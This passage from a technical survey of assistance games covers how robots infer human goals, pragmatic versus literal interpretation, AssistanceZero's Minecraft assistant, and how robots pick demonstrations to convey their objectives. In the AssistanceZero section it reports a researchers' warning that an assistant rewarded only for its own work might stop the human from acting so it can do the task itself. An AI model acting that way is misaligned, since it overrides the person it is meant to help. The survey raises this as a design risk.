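When the human is very noisy, mutual reasoning hardly helps, because the human's actions reveal little about the goal. But at β = 5, it more than doubles the success rate. These are calculated results for simulated humans who behave exactly as the robot's model predicts.

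### A cheaper calculation

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid the long list of rules. A *Bellman update*, the basic step of planning backwards, calculates the value of acting now from the values already worked out for later steps. Each plan for the robot already includes its reply to every possible human action. Because the human knows θ, the planner can calculate the value of each human action for each θ and find the one the human would choose. It can then discard every other rule and compare only the robot's own actions, which reduces the 2,187 options to 3.

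Malik and colleagues prove that the shortcut still finds the best pair of policies. It also works for imperfect humans. The planner then gives each human action a probability instead of assuming the human takes the best one. These probabilities can follow any pattern that depends on the values of the actions, such as noisy rationality.

In a cooking game with two ingredients, where each party could prepare either ingredient or nothing, the time needed to find the solution was:

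| Recipes | Options per step in the standard method | Standard method | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

When a third ingredient was added, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified update took five seconds. The same idea also improved approximate planners, which handled a game with about 10¹⁰ states.

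Once the researchers could solve larger games, they could see what good teaching looks like in them. In one game, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts by preparing meat. A human who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but preparing meat or bread might confuse the robot, because both recipes use them. A human who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes, so the robot takes the pause to mean that the human wants a sandwich. Optimal pairs always made the right meal in these tests, while literal pairs failed up to half the time.

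Another test varied the simulated human and the model of the human used to train the robot. Averaged over those training models, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time if the human taught, even if the human was noisy. If the human did not teach, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time with a rational human and 40% with a noisy one. Malik and colleagues also report encouraging signs from a pilot study with real people, which they call very preliminary.

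When several conventions work equally well, neither faster planning nor cooperative inference determines which one the human and robot will use. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours seems natural, but the opposite code works just as well if both the person and the robot expect it.

### One round of reasoning

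Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify games in which a robot can avoid most of this planning and reason about the human for only one round. Their method uses a chain of four models, each of which responds to the one before:

- **H0** is a noisily rational literal human.
- **R1** is a literal robot, which expects H0 and makes a noisily rational reply.
- **H2** is a pedagogic human, who predicts what R1 would conclude and do after each action, and prefers actions that lead to a better result for the team.
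- **R3** is a pragmatic robot, which expects H2 and takes the best action it can.

Only R3 acts in the world, and the other three are part of its calculations. When R3 calculates an action's value, it assumes that the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards. This assumption is usually too optimistic, but it is exactly right if a single human action reveals the goal.

In the running example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third block and the robot the fourth, each either at the side or on top. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape L needs one at the side and one on top. The team gains 1 point for each correct placement and loses 1 point for each wrong one.

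| Person's block | Robot's block | Reward if the person wants A | Reward if the person wants L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

#### The inference ceiling

A perfectly reliable literal person who wants A always places the block at the side. One who wants L can place the two blocks in either order, so they choose the side half the time. If the robot's starting belief in A is b, seeing a block at the side raises it to

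b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*, because a literal robot's belief in A cannot exceed it after this action, however rational the robot assumes the person to be. A ceiling appears whenever an action is optimal for more than one goal. The example of the grass and the pavement has the same structure, and with b = 1/2 the formula gives the literal robot's belief of two thirds.

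If b is 0.2 and the person places their block at the side, the robot's belief in A rises to 0.4 / 1.2 = 1/3. A robot that believes in A with probability p expects 2p points from placing its block at the side and 2(1 − p) from placing it on top, so it chooses the side only if p is above 1/2. At 1/3, it places its block on top and completes L. If the person instead places their block on top, the robot rules out A, places its own block at the side and also completes L. A person who wants A therefore gets L whatever they do, and the same is true for any starting belief below 1/3. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot *incorrigible* in the short term, since no action by the person would correct it.

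#### How the pragmatic robot gets past the ceiling

The way out depends on R1's replies being slightly random. With b = 0.2 and β = 1 for the robot, R1 replies to a block at the side by placing its own at the side 34% of the time. It replies to a block on top by placing its own on top only 12% of the time. H2 can use these figures to work out what each action is worth:

| Person's action | Expected reward if the person wants A | Expected reward if the person wants L |
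|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A literal person who wants L is indifferent between the two actions, but a pedagogic one prefers the top because it leaves R1 less uncertain and so less likely to reply wrongly. Someone who wants A still prefers the side. R3 can therefore interpret a block at the side as a request for A and a block on top as a request for L. As the person becomes perfectly reliable, R3's belief in A after seeing a block at the side approaches 1, even if it started at 0.01, and the robot then completes A.

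An ordinary person is less reliable than that. With the same formulas and a starting belief of 0.2, R3's belief in A after a block at the side is 31% if the person's β is 1, 53% if 3, 71% if 5 and 95% if 10. At β = 1, the pragmatic robot also builds the wrong shape.

Without randomness, R1 would complete L after either action, so H2 would gain nothing by choosing one over the other, and R3 would have no signal to interpret. The signal weakens as R1 becomes more consistent. If the robot's β rises from 1 to 10, the advantage of the top for someone who wants L falls from 0.44 points to about 0.0025. A perfectly rational person would still act on so small a difference, but a real person probably wouldn't notice it.

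#### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that R3 and H2 are an optimal pair if the game meets these conditions:

1. **Separable actions.** Every goal has at least one best action for H2, and none of its best actions is also best for another goal.
2. **Signalling at no cost.** After any of these actions, the team can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
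3. **Full rationality.** The result holds in the limit where β grows without bound for both the human and the robot.

The proof is that the person's action identifies the goal, the robot then behaves as if it had known the goal all along, and no team can do better than one in which both members know the goal. In the block example, the team earns the maximum of 2 points for either shape. An accompanying algorithm checks the first two conditions and, if they hold, returns the meaning of each action. Its running time grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

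These conditions exclude many games. The human must have at least as many actions as there are goals, since each goal needs its own action. The office-supplies game fails because it has infinitely many targets but only three human actions, and because a person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 points to send the right signal. The coloured-buttons game fails because pressing a button achieves nothing by itself, so H0 is indifferent between the buttons, R1 learns nothing from either, and H2 has no reason to prefer one. Reasoning from a literal human can break a tie only if the actions also contribute to the task.

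Lazarski and Fernández Fisac validated their work by calculating how the beliefs of R1 and R3 change for a range of starting beliefs and levels of rationality, always with two goals. They tested no participants, so the results confirm the mathematics but do not show whether people would place blocks as H2 does. Researchers also disagree about whether it is wise to deploy a pragmatic robot among people who may not be teaching.

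### When the person has to guess what the robot believes

All these solutions assume the human knows or can calculate the robot's belief, but a real person sees only what the robot does. Fisac and colleagues treat any errors in the person's estimate of this belief as part of the noise in their choices. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) models the estimate explicitly.

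The simulated human keeps 100 guesses about what the robot might believe. After each robot action, the human gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was likely. If the robot picks up spinach, for example, the human gives more weight to guesses that the robot believes the goal is salad. The human then draws a new set of 100 guesses in proportion to those weights, a technique called a *particle filter*, and chooses actions that would correct the belief the robot seems to have.

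Li and colleagues compared the method with three others in a kitchen and a grid world, repeating each experiment ten times. Their robot became more confident in the human's true preference than the others did, and earned the highest average reward in the larger kitchens. In another experiment, the human started with a random estimate of the robot's belief. With β = 10, the estimate settled after about 80 steps, which is already more than most people would have the patience for. It took 140 steps with β = 5 and 260 with β = 1, and it never settled with β = 0.5.

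Estimating the robot's belief accurately was also not enough to teach it well. The human with β = 10 estimated that belief better than the one with β = 5, but the robot ended up less sure of the true preference. Li and colleagues suggest that a highly rational human produces fewer instructive actions, though ten runs in one simulated kitchen are weak evidence. The method also drops the assumption that the human knows the robot's belief only on the human's side. When the robot interprets an action, it uses its own belief in place of the human's estimate of it, on the grounds that the two will eventually agree. The robot therefore still treats the human as someone who knows what it believes, even early on, when misunderstandings are most likely.

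### Learning a convention by playing

Another way to relax the assumptions is to let both parties learn from repeated play. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game with many short rounds, in which the human's goal may change from one round to the next. In each round, the human takes one action. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and responds. Both then see the reward.

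The pair needs something like a codebook that lists the human's action for each goal and the assistant's reply to each action. With ten goals, ten human actions and ten replies, there are 10²⁰ possible codebooks. *Assistance regret* is the difference between what the pair would have earned over all the rounds with the best fixed codebook and what it earned while learning.

The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best codebook's reward in every game unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same. Most computer scientists believe the classes are different, so the researchers compare their algorithms with this fraction of the reward instead of all of it.

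The 63% figure comes from diminishing returns. Each entry in the assistant's half of the codebook has the form "if the human does this, reply with that". The human uses whichever entry best suits the current goal, so a new entry adds less when there are already many good ones. General methods for problems with this structure guarantee 63% of the best possible value.

Over T rounds, the total shortfall from this benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving the guaranteed average takes 16 times as many rounds. If the human and robot agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new codebook through a sequence of actions, the total grows only as about T^(1/2), and halving the average takes only 4 times as many rounds.

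In the slower version, the human changes codebooks rarely, because the assistant cannot learn what a signal means if its meaning keeps changing. The assistant adapts quickly to whatever the human is doing, and needs to know only its own possible actions and the rewards it receives. The human has the much harder job of running an algorithm that optimizes both halves of the codebook. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove their guarantee for humans who follow that algorithm, which real people won't do. The theorems also require that the sequence of goals does not depend on how the game goes, and they do not cover a long task with a single goal, such as building a house.

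### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied such a task in *AssistanceZero*, using a version of the video game Minecraft. A human player sees the plan of a house, and an assistant who cannot see the plan helps to build it. The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten block types, and a player has more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any moment. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1 point. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Because the goals far outnumber the actions, the assistant cannot identify the goal from a single action.

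Laidlaw and colleagues made the problem manageable by fixing a model of the human and training the assistant to respond to it as well as possible. Even then, PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, failed. An assistant with little idea of the goal mostly places blocks incorrectly, so early in training it learned mainly that building loses points, and it ended up doing almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

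Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. A search of this kind needs to know what will happen after a move and what it will be worth. In an assistance game, both depend on things the assistant cannot see. AssistanceZero therefore uses a network with four outputs:

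- a probability for each of the assistant's possible actions
- an estimate of the total future reward
- a prediction of the goal, in the form of a probability for each block type at each location
- a prediction of the human's next action

The last two let the search estimate the reward and the next state. With a simulated human, the results on houses that the assistant had not seen in training were:

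| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during the game.

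The quality of the assistant also depends on the model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people building houses over 18 sessions. Two of the models simply maximized reward, one of them an approximation of noisy rationality. In this complex task, both predicted people's actions poorly and built much too fast, completing 96% and 97% of the house in five minutes, compared with 42% for people. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, completing at most 18% in that time. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning, which predicted actions almost as well as the best imitator and completed 44% in five minutes.

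In the final study, real people built the same house five times. After a practice attempt, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant and with an assistant trained to imitate expert helpers, in random order. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break others that were wrong for the same reason.

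This is the strongest evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for real people, but it tests only the assistant's half of the game. AssistanceZero learned to respond to a fixed model of how people build, and the researchers did not solve for how a person should teach it. The comparison with the imitating assistant was also somewhat uneven, because that assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated human throughout its training.

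## When the robot assumes the wrong kind of teacher

A designer usually has to decide how a robot will interpret people before knowing who will use it. Milli and Dragan asked whether a robot does worse when it interprets a pedagogic person literally or a literal person pragmatically. Their answer holds for every game in which the person and the robot have the same payoff.

### A ranking of the four pairs

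They proved that the four possible pairs always come in this order, from best to worst, though neighbours can tie:

1. pedagogic human, pragmatic robot
2. pedagogic human, literal robot
3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, pragmatic robot

The proof takes three lines, because each pair differs from the next in only one member:

- Pair 1 does at least as well as pair 2 because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human.
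- Pair 2 does at least as well as pair 3 because a pedagogic human has adapted to the literal robot, and so does no worse with it than a literal human would.
- Pair 3 does at least as well as pair 4 because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human.

This result assumes very little about the person. The robot has to respond as well as possible to the human it expects, but the person only has to avoid getting worse when they adapt, and can otherwise be irrational. The same proof works at any depth of mutual reasoning, so a robot that expects one more round of reasoning than the person carries out always ends up in the worst of the four human-robot pairs.

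The grass example shows how large the differences are. Suppose the robot's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true rule, so certainty in the truth scores 0 and the score falls as that probability falls. The robot then does best by applying Bayes' rule with the right model of the person. As worked out earlier, when grass is allowed, a literal human takes the pavement half the time and a pedagogic human a quarter of the time. After seeing the human take the pavement, the literal robot gives "forbidden" a probability of 2/3 and the pragmatic robot gives it 4/5. If the human crosses the grass, both robots become certain that grass is allowed and score 0.

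| Human | Robot | Score if forbidden | Score if allowed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | ln(4/5) = −0.22 | 1/4 × ln(1/5) = −0.40 | −0.31 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | ln(2/3) = −0.41 | 1/4 × ln(1/3) = −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Literal | Literal | ln(2/3) = −0.41 | 1/2 × ln(1/3) = −0.55 | −0.48 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | ln(4/5) = −0.22 | 1/2 × ln(1/5) = −0.80 | −0.51 |

When grass is forbidden, the pragmatic robot's stronger conclusion is right, and it scores better with either human. It scores worse when grass is allowed and the person takes the pavement anyway, which a literal human does twice as often as a pedagogic one. A robot that expected a perfect teacher could do even worse in that case. It would give "allowed" a probability of zero after seeing pavement, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single walk by a literal human could give it an infinitely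 bad score. If the robots only had to name the more likely rule, both would choose "forbidden" after seeing pavement and score the same, so the difference between them matters only when something depends on how sure the robot is.

Pairs 2 and 4, the two mismatches, are 0.17 apart in the grass example, mostly because pedagogic people tell either robot more. But a designer can choose only the robot. Choosing the pragmatic robot gains 0.027 with a pedagogic human and loses 0.037 with a literal human, so it does better on average if more than about 57% of people are pedagogic. The theorem guarantees that neither the gain nor the loss is negative, but which is larger depends on the task.

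### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on demonstrations from the 60 participants in Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. Some participants had only played, while the others had also been teaching. The robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions was true. Its model of a teacher used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to match the demonstrations best, so the pragmatic robot worked under favourable conditions.

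As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were just playing than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. With people who were teaching, the pragmatic robot should also have been more accurate than the literal one, but it was slightly less accurate, although the difference was not statistically significant. When simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model replaced the participants, the pragmatic robot was the more accurate one. Real teachers must therefore have departed from the model in some way that reduced the pragmatic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's.

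One possibility is that some of the people asked to teach were not teaching in the way the pedagogic model assumes. Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each participant better. It was the pedagogic model for only 70.0% of the teaching group, and the literal model for 89.7% of those who were just playing. They then simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model only 70% of the time. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed.

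In a second simulation, a teacher chose each step from the pedagogic model with some probability and from the literal model otherwise. When the researchers assumed the same probability for everyone, 0.5 fitted the participants best, and the pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate. When they estimated a separate probability for each person, accuracy fell to 90%. Variation between people therefore reduced accuracy more than the average teacher being only half pedagogic did.

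Milli and Dragan point out that this explains only part of the result. At 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways nobody has identified. Milli and Dragan regard these unknown differences as the main reason to prefer a literal robot. The evidence comes from one experiment with simple grids. Its participants thought they were teaching another person, and people who know their pupil is a robot might behave differently.

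### Why better predictions can give worse inferences

Giving the pragmatic robot a better model of its teachers did not make it interpret them more accurately. The better model was the half-and-half mixture, which predicted the same people's movements far better than either pure model did. Even a mixture with only 1% of one model was a large improvement in prediction.

Milli and Dragan use a small example to explain how this can happen. There are two targets, θ₁ and θ₂, which the robot considers equally likely, and three possible actions. The robot can use either of two models, which differ only for people whose target is θ₂.

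| True target | | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | Times observed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| θ₁ | Probability in both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| θ₂ | Times observed | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| θ₂ | Probability in model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| θ₂ | Probability in model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the nine observations four times as probable as model 2 does. To infer the target, though, the robot needs to know only how probable each action is under one target compared with the other. Both models agree that action 1 always means θ₁ and action 3 always means θ₂, so everything depends on the three times that someone took action 2. Model 1 gives each target a probability of 1/2 after action 2, so the probability of getting all three right is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125. Model 2 gives θ₁ a probability of 1/3 and θ₂ 2/3, which makes it 1/3 × 2/3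 × 2/3 = 4/27, or 0.148. The worse predictor is better at inferring targets. (The paper prints 8/81 for the second figure, which would reverse the conclusion, but this is a slip in an exponent.)

The example also depends on the robot wrongly treating the targets as equally common, when θ₂ accounts for six of the nine observations. The mistake in model 2 happens to compensate for this error. With the correct starting beliefs of 1/3 and 2/3, model 1 would beat model 2 by 0.148 to 0.128. A completely correct model would give the best inferences on average, but no model of people is completely correct. When two models are both wrong, one can predict better because it captures details unrelated to the target, such as the direction a teacher loops over safe tiles.

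Choosing a model by its predictions alone can mislead for another reason. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of their eight models of Minecraft builders and tested it with each of the others. The pure imitator predicted people's actions best, but the best assistants seemed to come from the models that combined imitation with planning. An imitator's small errors accumulate over a long game, so an assistant that practises with one gets used to a partner who is too slow.

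### The argument from control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that pragmatic robots have an advantage even if their model of the person is inaccurate. Such a robot responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control over the result. In their block-building game, the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in shape A. A literal robot then always completes shape L. With a pragmatic robot that expects a perfectly reliable teacher, the person can get A by placing a block at the side or L by placing one on top.

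Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do not calculate how people fare if they aren't teaching, but the answer follows from their reward table. A literal person who wants L places the block at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot then completes A, which is worth 0 to this person instead of 2, so their average is 1. If 20% of people want A, as the robot's starting belief implies, the averages are:

| Human | Robot | Reward if the person wants A | Reward if the person wants L | Average |
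|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Everyone who wants A gains from the pragmatic robot, even those who aren't trying to teach, because the side is the only sensible place for their block. People lose only if they want L and choose a position without thinking about the robot. A literal robot would always give them the right shape, but the pragmatic robot gives them the wrong one half the time. Because this group is so large, the average falls by 0.4 if nobody teaches. It rises by 0.4 if everybody does, so the pragmatic robot is better when more than half of people are pedagogic.

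That threshold depends a lot on the starting belief. At a starting belief of 0.1, the pragmatic robot loses 0.7 with literal people and gains 0.2 with pedagogic ones, so at least 78% of people must teach for it to be the better choice. At 0.3, it loses 0.1 and gains 0.6, so one teacher in seven is enough. Above 1/3, the two robots behave identically. Milli and Dragan's ranking holds in all these cases, but at 0.3 the pragmatic robot would be a good choice for a designer who knew nothing about the users.

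The averages also don't measure whether people can correct a mistake. Someone who wanted L and got A from the pragmatic robot can put the block on top next time, and the robot will then build L. The literal robot won't build A whichever position the person chooses. The argument from control is strongest when people use the same robot repeatedly and a mistake does little harm. It is weaker for a robot that saws planks to length, where the first misunderstanding ruins the wood. It also depends on people discovering which position means what, which nobody has tested. The pragmatic robot gives people this extra control because it assumes a reliable teacher, and that same assumption causes the harm. If it expects a very noisy person instead, it completes L every time, just as the literal robot does.

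### People who do not yet know what they want

The literal and the pedagogic human both know the target from the start. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what a robot can infer from someone who doesn't, such as a viewer still discovering which films they enjoy. The person finds out how rewarding each choice was, but the robot sees only the choices, so what it can learn depends on how the person learns.

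Suppose first that the person has *no regret*, which means that their average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The robot can then do well by assuming that the person's last choice is their favourite. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that in the simplest setting, where the situation never changes, this rule loses at most one point more in total than the limit on the person's own losses. They also prove that no method can guarantee to recover how rewarding each option is, because for any method there is a no-regret learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to the number of choices. If a viewer settles on thrillers, for example, the robot can tell that thrillers are their favourite, but not whether comedies are a close second or a distant one.

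A robot can learn more from someone who keeps making mistakes than from someone who stops. If the person's estimates of the rewards approach the true values but their choices stay noisily rational, the robot can infer from how often they choose each option how far apart the rewards are. Someone with β = 1 who ends up choosing three options 67%, 24% and 9% of the time values each about one point above the next. The robot must know β to infer this. If the person's β is really 3, the same percentages mean the gaps are only a third of a point, and a robot that assumes β = 1 will overestimate every difference threefold.

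### Noticing the mismatch and acting on it

A robot that could tell what kind of partner it had would not need to make the same assumption about everyone. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this ability in three language models released in 2025. The models received written instructions for building with coloured blocks, some of which left out a colour or a number. The natural inference is that the missing detail matches the structure just built. One speaker left out details only when that inference was correct. The other was reliable only about what she said explicitly, and the inference was wrong for 8 of her 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker had intended, so it could learn which kind of speaker it had.

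In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. After incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's confidence was 0.6 points lower with the unreliable speaker, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.28 points lower and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.1 points lower. There was no such difference after complete instructions, so the models had not come to distrust everything that speaker said.

In the second experiment, a correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. The model could ask one question per instruction, with 5 points deducted each time. Under this scoring, asking raises the expected score whenever the model is less than 75% sure. A good builder would therefore never question the reliable speaker, and would soon ask the other one about every incomplete instruction. None of the models did this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and got 73.1% of the structures right. Gemini asked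 each speaker about 12 questions, so with the reliable speaker it lost nearly 60 of a possible 200 points by asking for answers it could have inferred. Claude asked the reliable speaker 8.5 questions and the other 9.5, and had the highest accuracy, at 89.4%.

People did adapt. In a version where typed questions went unanswered, the 40 participants who asked at least one did so on 27.5% of trials with the reliable speaker and 37.1% with the other. The comparison is rough, because people lost no points for asking and half the sample never asked. The models' behaviour still shows that a system can reflect a mismatch in its stated confidence but fail to use that information when it acts. Newer models may do better, and the experiment covers only one kind of inference.

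### How much a small error can cost

If every model of people is somewhat wrong, it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward the robot infers. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the robot's model predicts, but whose reward function the robot gets badly wrong. Skalse and Abate's later proof about mild misspecification reaches a similar conclusion. However, Hong and colleagues could construct this person only by changing the probabilities of the exact actions that appeared in the demonstrations, and it is hard to see why a real person would behave like that.

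The encouraging result requires an extra condition, called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, this means that as the reward for something rises, the probability of any particular action cannot rise again once it has fallen. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average difference between the model and the person, so halving that difference halves the limit. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases appear to meet the condition, though they give a simple navigation task that violates it.

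The researchers tested the idea on simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning, and then on recordings of ten people playing a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed near-optimal play was wrong about where the pad was. The error shrank steadily as the researchers moved the robot's assumptions towards a model that imitated the players.

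This is consistent with Milli and Dragan's tables, because the theorem only limits the size of the error, and the actual error can still grow within that limit when a model improves. The test with real players was also easy in two ways. The robot had to infer only one number, and Hong and colleagues pooled all ten players into a single imitated person, which removed the individual variation that hurt the pragmatic robot in the simulations based on the coloured tiles.

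A robot's wrong model of a person can do more harm than the person's irrational behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know which bias a simulated person has with robots that always assume noisy rationality. The harm from wrongly assuming noisy rationality was much greater than the differences between biases. Hong and colleagues, citing the same work, add that a robot that knows the bias can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they look only a few steps ahead and never consider a larger one further away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one, and will then choose the nearby one for the person.

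## How a robot chooses what to show a person

A robot car that brakes hard before changing lanes can alarm its passengers, unless they know it puts safety well ahead of speed. The robot knows its own reward function and the person has to infer it, which reverses the usual roles. Passengers would eventually work it out from ordinary journeys, but the robot can speed this up by choosing what to show them.

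### Choosing the next example

The standard method tries out each possible lesson on a simulated learner:

1. Take a situation that the robot could show, such as a lane change in traffic.
2. Work out what the robot would do there, given its true reward function.
3. Use Bayes' rule to simulate how the person's belief would change after seeing it.
4. Repeat this for every other situation, and show the one that leaves the person with the highest belief in the truth.
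5. Start again from the new belief, and stop when no further example would raise it.

The robot chooses only the situation and acts in it as it normally would. It does not take detours to make a point, as people did when teaching with coloured tiles. The simulated person is also a literal learner, who does not consider why the robot chose that situation.

Suppose a car is defensive, and a new passenger thinks it is equally likely to be defensive or aggressive. The car could show them three situations:

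| Situation | What the car does | Probability if defensive | Probability if aggressive | Passenger's belief in "defensive" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | Keeps its lane at the speed limit | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Slow car ahead | Stays behind it | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% |
| Lane change with a car alongside | Brakes and merges behind | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

The open road is the most typical example, since most driving looks like that, but it teaches the passenger nothing because both kinds of car would behave the same way there. The lane change is the most informative. If only one situation in twenty is like it, a passenger who just watches the car drive will see one every 20 situations, on average.

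For the second example, the slow car ahead would raise the belief from 90% to 94.7%, and another lane change would raise it to 98.8%, so the method shows another lane change. This is the right choice for the simulated passenger, who can work out from lane changes how the car will behave everywhere else, but real passengers may not be able to do that.

### Which model of the learner helps real people

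Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tested the method with a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. The car's reward function weighed five things, including its distance from other cars, its acceleration and its progress towards its goal. By varying the goal and the position and speed of one other car, the researchers created 21,216 situations. Three types of situation revealed something about the car's priorities. In the first, the car could merge ahead of another car or behind it; in the second, it could follow a car in front or pass it; and in the third, it could get away from a tailgater by changing lanes or speeding up.

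The simplest model of the learner assumes that people rule out every reward function for which the path they saw is not optimal. With this model, the method chose a single example, because every candidate reward function would have produced a slightly different path in that situation. A person watching a short animation probably can't detect those differences, although a computer can.

The researchers therefore designed approximate models, in which the learner compares the path they saw with the path that each candidate would have produced. Candidates whose paths are close enough survive. The models differ in how the learner measures the distance d between two paths:

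- **Reward:** how much less the observed path would earn under the candidate reward function
- **Position:** how far apart the two paths are on the road, on average
- **Manoeuvre:** whether the car does the same kind of thing, such as merging behind

They also differ in how the learner uses that distance. One learner rules out any candidate whose d is above some threshold. The other keeps every candidate but weights it in proportion to exp(−λd), where λ sets how strongly distance counts against it. Combining this gradual rule with the reward distance gives the same formula as noisy rationality, so the model that robots usually assume for people is also one possible model of how people interpret robots.

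Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched the examples chosen with one of the models. They then saw six new situations, with four possible paths in each, and picked the path they thought best matched the car's style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which raised their score if they were right and lowered it if they were wrong.

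People who saw examples from the approximate model that measures position and rules candidates out scored best, and significantly higher than those who saw the exact model's single example (p = 0.025). The other approximate models did not do much better than the exact one. Of the three distances, the reward distance did worst, though the differences between them fell just short of significance. The number of examples people saw barely correlated with their scores. However, Huang and colleagues picked the best of the five approximate models after seeing the results, then compared it with the exact model using the same participants, which makes a chance finding more likely.

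A harder test is whether chosen examples teach people better than random ones. Another group watched the car in eight random situations. People who saw the best model's examples scored higher than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23).

The researchers found a likely reason in the errors. People did well on manoeuvres they had already seen. But if they had seen the car merge behind another car and never ahead of one, they tended to think it always merged behind, and did worse than people who had seen neither. The researchers changed the method to show any missing manoeuvres once further examples would add little to the simulated belief. With this change, the best model's examples beat random ones (p = 0.049), whereas random examples that covered every manoeuvre did not (p = 0.159). The first result is only just significant, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that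 they did not correct for multiple comparisons. They conclude that inferring a reward function is only part of how people learn from a robot. People may also copy what they have seen, or first predict the type of manoeuvre and then fill in the details.

### Difficulty and surprise

The most informative example may also be too hard to learn from. Lee (2024) tries to account for this in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. The thesis draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's *zone of proximal development*, the range of things a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

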